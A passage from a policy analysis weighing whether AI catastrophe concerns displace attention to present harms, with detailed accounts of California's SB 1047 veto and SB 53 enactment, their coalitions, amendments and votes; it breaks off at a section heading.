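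Talk of catastrophe could still crowd out coverage of present harms at particular times. In the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google were in the news, editors may have dropped stories about bias that they would otherwise have run. Testing this would require counting such stories week by week and estimating how many would have run without the news about catastrophe. No published study seems to have done this.

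### Bills, hearings and summits

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, provide the best count for Washington. They analysed 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. For each risk they counted how many documents mentioned it and how many described specific measures against it:

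| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, but almost equal numbers make detailed proposals about each. The idea that AI might pursue its own goals, the closest to what critics call science fiction, appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination. Washington has neglected other parts of the ethics agenda much more than discrimination. Only one document in six years had detailed measures against the concentration of power, and only seven dealt in detail with inequality and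 job quality.

Talk of extinction is unlikely to have caused that neglect. Far more documents discussed security flaws in AI systems (332), unreliable systems (261) and competitive races between companies or countries (251). If another subject did crowd out labour and corporate power, it was more likely security or competition than runaway AI. Hung and colleagues suggest that questions about who gains and loses from AI are rarely addressed because the parties find it hard to agree on them.

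The counts have serious limits. A minor proposal counts as much as a major executive order. The archive leaves out general laws, such as civil-rights statutes, that already cover some discrimination by AI. A language model classified the documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran that project, found that the model tended to overstate how much they covered. Above all, the counts combine the whole period, so they can't show whether attention to discrimination fell as attention to catastrophe rose.

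State legislatures have been much busier. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by July more than half the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws that term. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* and calls them by far the largest category. In March, however, the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, had counted 188 bills on deepfakes and only 22 on chatbots. The totals evidently depend on the date and on how the bills are sorted. For 2025, AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later* reports that the largest group of bills, a fifth of the total, concerned governments' own use of AI.

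By any of these counts, state legislators were mostly not working on catastrophe. They were also writing fewer broad bills. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes separate bills for employment, health care, chatbots and frontier models. Clauses on frontier models and hiring therefore seldom compete for space in the same bill, though the separate bills may compete for a committee's time.

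An ethics scholar could answer that chatbots and deepfakes are present harms but not the ones AI ethics has worked on longest. Colorado removed its duties to prevent discrimination in the same year that chatbot bills multiplied. In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier models, in autumn 2025 and vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work a few weeks later. But he could have signed both, so the veto doesn't show that the frontier-model law displaced the workplace bill. If legislators did lose interest in discrimination, they seem, judging by the numbers, to have turned to children and chatbots, an issue that doesn't belong to either camp.

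The first global summit on AI safety, in November 2023, is better evidence that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and the fourth with harm to society. The British organisers said that existing international and national processes could deal better with harms such as bias. Those processes received less attention from heads of government, which weakens the case for dividing the work this way. By contrast, only one of the US Senate's nine AI Insight Forums was entirely about catastrophic risks.

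Some meetings cover both present harms and catastrophe. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a congressional round table in April 2026 where members asked about government data, pornographic deepfakes and AI systems that might refuse military orders, before the conversation turned to existential fears. Who gets invited may matter as much as the topic. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that people from the technology industry dominated the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. Ethics and safety advocates were competing for the remaining seats.

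### Grants and researchers

No published study seems to trace whether money for AI safety has reduced money for AI ethics. The grant totals show that safety's largest funder spends far more than its nearest counterpart on the ethics side, but they don't show that ethics lost money as a result. The two fields get their money from different people. If Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz stopped funding work on AI risk, they would be more likely to fund another effective-altruist cause than algorithmic fairness.

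Funders of AI ethics organisations did not withdraw after the alarm about extinction in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, and the larger Humanity AI pledge followed in 2025. ChatGPT alone might have prompted this funding, and the foundations might have given even more without the talk of extinction. The 2023 grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but they are weak evidence about any slower effect because a foundation can take a year or more to change its priorities.

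Displacement is more plausible where both fields compete for the same resources, such as a government research budget, a university post or a place on a company's responsible AI team. A computer-science department that hires someone to work on loss of control may have one fewer post for a specialist in fairness. Better stipends in AI safety could also attract doctoral students who would otherwise have studied discrimination. Nobody seems to have measured this, although records of grants, job advertisements and dissertation topics would make it possible.

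### Results that would settle the question

An experiment would have to make people choose between problems to show that the ethics objection is right about public opinion. Researchers could ask them to divide a fixed budget between several AI problems, or to say which bill a legislature should take up first. If people who had read about extinction consistently gave less to present harms, and a second team replicated the result, Hoes and Gilardi's ratings would no longer be much evidence against the objection. If the shares held steady, or extinction took its share from subjects unrelated to AI, the objection would fail as a claim about the public.

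Researchers could test the objection in legislatures by comparing states that took up a frontier-model bill with similar states that did not. The objection would be right if the first group then heard and passed fewer bills on discrimination, surveillance and work, and did not make up for it in later sessions. If that group passed as many such bills or more, the objection would be wrong, provided the comparison covered enough states to detect a loss worth worrying about. Committee staff could give more direct evidence if they reported that a chair had dropped one bill to make room for another. The test for funding is whether funders and universities that used to support ethics work moved their support to safety and nobody replaced it.

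Even if talk of catastrophe drew only a little attention away from present harms, the camps would still disagree about whether that was acceptable. Suppose that every ten hearings on frontier models displaced one hearing on discrimination. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe near zero would think a hearing had been wasted on a fantasy, while someone who puts it at a few per cent would think it a small loss for the benefit.

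## California's SB 1047: who was for and against

Advocates of a single coalition expect unions and campaign groups to win over politicians whom AI safety groups can't persuade alone. A California bill, SB 1047, was an early test of this in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. It gained supporters from outside AI safety and passed both chambers comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

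### What the bill required

SB 1047 targeted companies that train very large models. The June version covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that this threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time, so the bill covered no existing model.

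The bill dealt only with "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; equally severe harm from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable severity.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety plan that named the tests the developer would run. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put safeguards in place. Developers would also have had to report serious incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass an outside audit. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check the identity of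 any customer buying enough to train such a model. The bill would also have protected employees who reported violations to the attorney general.

Under the June version of the bill, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The committee's staff called the bill's duties "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" from the industry.

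### Three sponsors, three reasons

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that promote it and often help write it. SB 1047 had three, and they made different arguments for it in the letters that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted in April.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's lobbying arm, cited the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, the youth organisation now called Encode, stressed that the bill would make the largest developers follow practices that leading companies already used, without burdening small developers.

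Economic Security California Action hardly mentioned catastrophe. (The committees list it under its national name, Economic Security Project Action.) It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control both the cloud computing and the large models that everyone else needs, and can favour their own businesses. To address this, the bill required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and stop discriminating between customers. It also required the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups.

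So the bill was a small omnibus from the beginning, combining a safety group's main demand with a demand about concentrated corporate power. CalCompute stayed in the bill to the end. Even the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, praised the cluster while continuing to oppose the bill. One letter-writer quoted by the Senate committee worried that if private donors paid for the cluster, the money would probably come from the big AI companies, which might then gain influence over their regulators.

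Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, said that people could support it without believing that an AI would wake up and kill everyone, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. They only had to worry that AI might help hackers attack the power grid or help someone make a biological weapon.

### The supporters in June

When the Assembly privacy committee heard the bill on 18 June, 39 organisations had registered support. They fall roughly into these groups:

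| Kind of organisation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors, mostly start-ups | 19 | Elicit, AE Studio, Mythos Ventures |
| AI safety groups | 14 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Redwood Research, MIT AI Alignment |
| Labour, progressive and community groups | 4 | SEIU California, Indivisible CA StateStrong, Latino Community Foundation, Economic Security Project Action |
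| Youth organisations | 1 | Encode Justice |
| Universities | 1 | Chapman University |

Some supporters could go in another row. Gladstone AI is a company, but it is listed with the safety groups because it advises governments on catastrophic risk. Higher Ground Labs is listed with the investors, but it backs technology for progressive campaigns. Wherever the borderline cases go, about five in six supporters were safety groups or technology businesses. Several of the safety groups were tiny, and two were university clubs. SEIU California, the state branch of the service workers' union, was the only union on the list and probably represented more people than all the other supporters combined.

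The Senate committee listed 41 supporters in April, and 36 of them were still listed in June. SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University had joined by then. The five no longer listed included a council of ironworkers' unions and the Future of Life Institute. The institute still supported the bill, and its director of US policy, Landon Klein, defended it in August in Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world*. The ironworkers may have withdrawn their support or may not have sent another letter.

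The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which campaign for civil liberties in technology, registered as "support if amended". The list doesn't include the amendments they wanted. They were among the listed groups closest to the ethics camp's work on surveillance.

### What the ethics institutes said

Neither committee listed the AI Now Institute, DAIR or Data & Society as a supporter or opponent. There seems to be no public record of any of the three taking a formal position on SB 1047 before the veto. DAIR's Alex Hanna has since criticised the bill, but only in a podcast remark.

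They may have had no staff for a state bill in California, or may have seen no reason to spend time on a danger they considered remote, so their silence doesn't show that they disliked the bill. Another bill that session, AB 2930, was much closer to their interests. It would have required anyone using an automated tool for important decisions to assess the tool's effects every year and notify the people concerned. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly privacy committee, wrote the bill, which did not become law either.

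Her committee's staff combined the two camps' arguments in their analysis of SB 1047. It quotes at length from the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and also quotes the Biden administration's principles on algorithmic discrimination and a demand by the advocacy group TechEquity that developers prove their tools do no harm. TechEquity was not among the registered supporters, and the bill gave it nothing on discrimination. Legislative staff could evidently see the two agendas as parts of one subject without the organisations behind them working together.

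### The opponents

Nine business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill in April. By June there were 19, and two more were opposed unless its author amended it. Some had little obvious connection with frontier models, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply equipment for roadworks. This suggests that a chamber of commerce can add allies to a list of opponents, much as a safety group can add them to a list of supporters.

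In June the chamber objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. Its *Floor Alert* of 23 August, for Assembly members about to vote, focused on liability. The chamber compared a model to an engine and asked whether the engine's designer should be liable if someone later built it into a dangerous car. By then the bill required developers only to take reasonable care, so the comparison had less force than it would against a rule that made them guarantee safety. Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care of developers.

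Google, Meta and OpenAI each wrote to oppose the bill. OpenAI said the federal government should regulate AI and that a California law might drive companies out of the state. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator ran the fiercest campaign against it. Microsoft told KQED it had taken no position. Elon Musk said it was "a tough call" but that the state should probably pass the bill.

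The opposition of fellow Democrats may have mattered more to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, whose districts include parts of Silicon Valley, also opposed it, as did San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Khanna is a prominent progressive, so the party did not split simply between its left and its business wing.

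The academic opponents were harder to dismiss as self-interested, though some had money at stake. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which studies the technology's effects on society, argued that the bill would harm American innovation. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that she had also founded World Labs, a company that had raised $230 million. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who also runs an AI investment fund, told KQED that the bill addressed "hypothetical risks" of AI rather than the concrete risks of its uses.

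In September, Berkeley and Stanford professors, company founders and investors signed an *Open Letter* asking the governor to veto the bill. It had 228 signatures, at least four of them duplicates. The Berkeley computer scientist Joseph Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill the open-source models that researchers need, even for work on AI safety. Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked the governor to regulate "use cases" instead.

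Opponents also borrowed an argument from AI ethics. According to Kohler and Klaus, opponents said the bill did nothing about more realistic problems such as disinformation, discrimination and job losses. Supporters answered that other bills could deal with those. This was fair, but it would have been more convincing from an organisation known for its work on discrimination.

### What the amendments changed

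The first round of changes in the Assembly made the bill stricter. In June, Bauer-Kahan's committee removed an exemption that would have let developers certify in advance that a model was harmless. It also required outside audits and explicitly barred anyone from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The August amendments went the other way, mostly in response to the industry:

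| Subject | June version | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer owes | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm |
| Criminal penalties | Possible, for perjury | None |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division under a board | The board, without the division |
| Someone who fine-tunes (trains further) another company's model | Responsible above 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Responsible from $10 million of spending |
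| CalCompute | Included | Included |

Without the division, developers would have sent their safety plans to the attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The largest concession was probably losing the power to fine a careless company before anyone was hurt. A fine after a catastrophe may come too late to matter, especially if the damage far exceeds what the company can pay.

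Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom, since the state had a large budget deficit. He insisted that he would not accept amendments that made the bill weak.

SB 1047 shows that a frontier-model bill can be diluted even when its allies' demands aren't the cause. It lost much of its content on catastrophic risk because of pressure from AI companies and a tight budget. None of the August changes made room for a demand from a union, a civil-rights group or the sponsor that wanted CalCompute. However, the bill carried only one small addition, and a coalition with more demands might have had a harder time in those negotiations.

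The amendments partly won over one company, Anthropic. In July it had written to Wiener that it could not support the bill unless he made it less rigid. After the August changes, it wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported cautious support, while Brice wrote that Anthropic had declined to support or oppose the final version. Both descriptions are accurate, since the company praised the bill but did not ask the governor to sign it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called his competitors' threats to leave California "just theater".

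The trade associations gave up nothing in return. In the August alert, the chamber said that no amount of clarification could fix the bill.

### The votes

The bill won large majorities in the legislature before most of its outside allies backed it. The Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Two Assembly committees then approved it 8–0 and 9–1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*.

The Assembly's final vote, on 28 August, was 48–16 according to the official count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists every name. Other accounts differ. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* gave the vote as 41–9, CalMatters (2024) as 48–15, and Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, as 49–15. LAist's figure may be an early count, because a bill needs 41 votes to pass and members can add theirs afterwards. The Senate approved the Assembly's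 changes the next day by an official vote of 30–9, according to FastDemocracy, though Wiener's office gave it as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

Wiener's office called both votes bipartisan, but the 48 Assembly votes in favour came from 46 Democrats and only two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. Seven Democrats and nine Republicans voted no, and nine Democrats and six Republicans did not vote. Few Republicans supported the bill even though it had no clause on discrimination or disinformation to put them off. They may have objected to regulation in general, or to a bill that business groups opposed.

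Overriding a veto takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. The nine Democrats who had not voted could have made up the difference, but many legislators who will vote for a bill won't humiliate the leader of their own party by overriding a veto.

### The allies who came in September

Most of the well-known organisations outside AI safety that supported SB 1047 did so after it had passed the legislature and was awaiting Newsom's decision. In September the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women, each wrote to him urging him to sign the bill. The Verge published the letters in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* and spoke to some of the people behind them.

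SAG-AFTRA, which has 160,000 members, called SB 1047 "a measured first step". It described the bill's rules on cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its own experience was of fake pornography and stolen likenesses. NOW, which has about 500,000 members, took the experts' warnings seriously and said the harm would fall disproportionately on women and other vulnerable groups. Its president, Christian Nunes, saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold technology companies to account. Fund Her sounded the most like a safety group, warning of a race to build the first "independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late for guardrails. Its founder, Valerie McGinty, also pointed to the damage social media had done to children.

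Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of the large platforms, had started slightly earlier. Before the Assembly vote, it asked Californians to contact their representatives, prompting hundreds of emails and dozens of calls. In the days before the veto, its campaign sent Newsom's office more than 550 emails, made nearly 100 calls and collected over 7,300 signatures on a petition open to people anywhere in the world. Its *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024) said that AI already threatened democracy, civil rights and the environment, and might cause other catastrophic harms. More than a hundred Hollywood figures added their own letter in the last full week before the veto.

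The September letters are a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement. The actors were worried about their faces and voices, NOW about women, Accountable Tech about monopolies, and the Center for AI Safety about extinction, but they could all ask the governor to sign the bill. None of the new allies demanded an amendment in return, and by then the bill could no longer be amended.

But their effort was modest. A few hundred emails is a small number in a state of nearly 40 million people. SAG-AFTRA asked its members on X to support the bill, but there is no sign that it threatened Newsom with consequences if he refused to sign it. NOW came closest to political pressure when it reminded him that women had voted for him "time and time again" because of his record on abortion and equal pay. That reminder was weaker because he was in his second and last term as governor.

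### Two polls, two questions

Each side could point to a poll. Brice reports that nearly 80% of voters nationwide supported the bill in a September YouGov survey. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against.

The wording of the chamber's question explains much of the difference. The chamber told people that the bill would create a state agency to determine how AI models could be developed, and that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. The first claim had some basis until August, when Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division from the bill, though even before then the bill did not require anyone to apply for a licence. The second was misleading, because a firm that could not spend $100 million on training a model, or $10 million on modifying a very large one, had no duties as a developer.

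A friendlier question biases answers the other way, because few people object to companies testing a dangerous product. The polls therefore show that voters had no settled view of SB 1047 and would accept either description. Voters who first hear about a bill from a pollster rarely punish a governor for vetoing it.

### The veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

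He objected mainly that the bill picked out models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also ignored whether anyone was using a system in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and said he would develop them with experts, including Li, who had opposed the bill.

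Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, countered that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. Newsom's complaint about basic functions seems mistaken. The bill's standards concerned whether a model could help cause mass casualties or enormous damage, and a model that can do simple tasks, such as writing a shopping list, may also be able to help someone make a weapon.

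The point about small models is stronger. Developers can now get much more out of a given amount of computing power than they could in 2024, so a fixed threshold misses more over time. The bill would have partly addressed this by having a state agency update the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted that only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the law.

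### Would a different coalition have changed his mind?

One explanation of the veto is that the coalition behind the bill was too narrow. In June it consisted mainly of safety groups and start-ups, which have few members and little influence in state politics. Newsom's stated objection also appears to support this view. He objected that the bill did not consider whether AI systems involved critical decisions or sensitive data. Laws against algorithmic discrimination deal with both, so a bill that covered them might have met his objection.

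There are good reasons to doubt that an alliance with AI ethics advocates would have saved the bill. It passed the legislature easily, though a lack of popular allies should have hurt it there too, and by September it had the support of SEIU and SAG-AFTRA. Trade associations had been saying since June that the state should regulate high-risk uses instead of the technology, so Newsom may have been repeating an industry argument rather than asking for what the ethics camp wants. A year later he vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work, which covered the kind of critical decision he said SB 1047 had overlooked. Adding such rules to SB 1047 might have given him another reason to veto it.

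SAG-AFTRA's experience fits this explanation especially poorly. In the same month, Newsom gave the union new protection against AI copies of performers. It had influence with him on its own issue, but not on a bill about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He may have thought the union cared much less about SB 1047, and its late support for the bill would have given him reason to think so.

The coalition's narrowness probably helped the bill's opponents in one way. Because no leading ethics institute backed the bill, they could contrast "hypothetical" risks with real ones without anyone from AI ethics contradicting them. A joint statement that California needed laws on both kinds of risk would have made that harder, but it is unclear whether it would have changed Newsom's decision.

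SAG-AFTRA, NOW and Fund Her came too late to help shape the bill, but their lateness is a weaker explanation for why Newsom rejected it. They wrote after the legislature had finished with the text, so they could not offer him an amendment in exchange for his signature. They also had only a few weeks to persuade him, while business groups had been organising since April. But SEIU California had supported the bill since June, and a letter sent in September could still reach Newsom while he was making up his mind.

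An earlier start would have helped only if Newsom had been willing to negotiate, and Wiener suggests that he was not. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill. If Newsom's office did not share its objections, the coalition had nothing to bargain over in June or August, however many members it had. Wiener had an obvious reason to blame the governor, but Newsom had already said publicly that he worried about overregulating the industry, without saying which clauses he would accept.

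The remaining possibility, that no coalition would have persuaded Newsom to sign this bill, fits the evidence best. He stressed in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The largest of them wanted a veto, as did Pelosi and several other powerful Democrats, and he trusted Li's judgement. Accountable Tech said that he had "caved to industry pressure". He may instead have found the opponents' arguments convincing, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

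Governor Newsom did not oppose every law on frontier models, since he signed SB 53 in 2025. So if nothing could have changed his mind in 2024, he was objecting to this bill's text, with its liability provisions and shutdown requirement, and perhaps to its timing. More allies might have helped the sponsors find out sooner which parts he would never accept. His office's correspondence with the sponsors that summer would be the best evidence of whether he gave them the chance to find out.

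## California's SB 53: more allies, a narrower bill

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another frontier-model bill by Senator Wiener. SB 53 had more supporters than SB 1047, which advocates of a coalition can cite in their favor, but it also asked much less of AI companies, which supports those who fear dilution. The same legislature also passed union-backed bills on AI at work, so the record offers some evidence of whether unions and AI safety advocates helped each other.

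After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group to advise him on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. SB 53 began as a modest bill to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The working group reported in June, and in July Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Because the unanimous vote came before these additions, it is weak evidence of support for the law Newsom signed.

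### The two bills side by side

In their analysis *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The table gives the final text of both bills, with the supporters and opponents the committee listed in June 2024 and September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
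| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action |
| Supporters | 39, about half of them companies and investors | 54, mostly safety groups, children's and youth groups, and technology watchdogs |
| Opponents | 19, and 2 more unless amended | 5, and 4 more unless amended |
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
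| Main duties | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, follow a safety plan, take reasonable care | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | Required | None |
| Liability for a disaster | The attorney general could sue a developer that had not taken reasonable care | Nothing beyond existing law |
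| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Final votes | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Assembly 57–7, Senate 29–8 |
| Outcome | Vetoed | Signed |

SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent certain disasters, while SB 53 requires them to publish a framework explaining whether and how they try to do so, and lets them set their own standards. A company can therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. But because companies must follow their frameworks, the state can enforce promises that used to be voluntary.

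SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, ten times SB 53's $1 million, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, divides SB 53's $1 million by 50 deaths, the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, and gets $20,000 a life. This calculation is a little unfair, since the fine is for breaking the law's rules or the company's own framework, not for the deaths. Victims could still sue, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place.

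### Who joined and who stayed away

The 54 supporters fall roughly into 15 safety groups, 14 groups that campaign for children, girls, parents or young people, eight privacy groups and technology watchdogs, eight companies and investors, three labour organisations and a few others. Most of the growth since 2024 came from the children's groups and the watchdogs, while the number of companies fell by more than half.

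Several of the newcomers have the members or the reputation that safety groups lack. The California Federation of Labor Unions represents unions across the state. Common Sense Media is well known to parents for its reviews of films and apps. TechEquity Action campaigns for economic justice in the technology industry, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy advocates for human rights in AI law. Oakland Privacy had asked for amendments to SB 1047 but fully supported SB 53. Anthropic, which had stopped short of asking Newsom to sign SB 1047, also endorsed SB 53.

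The best-known AI ethics institutes, the AI Now Institute, DAIR and Data & Society, again did not register support. Neither did the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP or the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had offered conditional support in 2024, was also absent. The alliance therefore joined safety groups with unions, parents and technology watchdogs, and overlapped only slightly with AI ethics. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women had all backed SB 1047, but none of them registered support for SB 53.

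Sixteen of the supporters signed up between the July and September hearings, while legislators were weakening the bill. This timing doesn't prove that a weaker bill attracts more allies, because the September amendments appeared in print less than a week before the hearing, and staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

At least two of the listed groups criticized the final bill. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that it found the narrower protection "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if California never passed another AI safety law, this one would be "nowhere near good enough". Both groups had supported an earlier version of the bill, as the September list shows.

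### What legislators cut, and who had asked

SB 53 was strongest in July, after the Assembly privacy committee had amended it. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is best known in this field for bills on automated decisions, an ethics issue. Yet her committee added several of the safety camp's demands to SB 53. It introduced yearly independent audits from 2030, arguing that students can't be expected to grade their own exams honestly. It also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. Most of the committee's additions on audits and penalties had been removed by 5 September.

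The California Chamber of Commerce had sent a long letter in July on behalf of several trade associations. The next table compares the main cuts with public objections from the chamber or others.

| Subject | After the July hearing | Signed law | Known objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None from a named party |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | The chamber opposed giving the attorney general this power |
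| Largest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | The chamber wanted time to correct mistakes and a focus on serious failures |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers, board members | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | The chamber opposed counting contractors as employees |
| Theft of a model | Always reported | Reported only if it causes injury or death | None from a named party |
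| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned unless made reasonably and in good faith | The chamber wanted to punish only intentional or reckless falsehoods |

The closest match concerns the power to decide who is subject to the law. The chamber wrote that the attorney general should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over this, and suggested a yearly review by a legislative committee. In the final law, the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature every year, and only the legislature can change the definitions.

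The law narrowed whistleblower protection more than the chamber's letter had asked. The chamber had suggested a new legal category, "covered person", to protect contractors without calling them employees. Instead, contractors lost their protection, including the outside testers and auditors who may be the first to see a problem. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on this point. He defended the result as a balance, because the companies feared their trade secrets would get out if too many people could make protected disclosures.

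Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for removing the audits or cutting the penalty. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He also said that Wiener had talked to the trade association TechNet and that Anthropic had given technical assistance. When the newspaper asked who had requested which change, Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer these questions". The Senate released letters to its committees but withheld any communications with Wiener.

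Even so, the evidence suggests that industry pressure played the larger part. Committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and several of the cuts match requests in the chamber's letter. The chamber did not get everything it asked for. It wanted the law to select models by their danger rather than developers by their size, but legislators kept the revenue threshold and raised it from $100 million to $500 million. They also did not grant its request for 60 days to correct violations. The governor's office took part in the talks, but no published document shows what it asked for.

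There is no evidence that a union or a privacy group gave up a safety provision to get something it wanted more. The bill's one economic measure, CalCompute, survived, with three of the 14 seats on its planning body reserved for labour. Keeping CalCompute did not require dropping the audits.

Two allies, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, had backed the bill for its broad whistleblower protection, but that protection was cut, and a sponsor from the safety side defended the cut. The final bill also gave safety groups less than they wanted on model theft. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute said that the theft of a model "should be a huge, huge red flag" even before anyone is hurt, because a thief can remove the model's safeguards. Since no supporter has a veto in a single-issue alliance, the sponsors could accept the final bargain without asking the others.

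### Why Newsom signed this one

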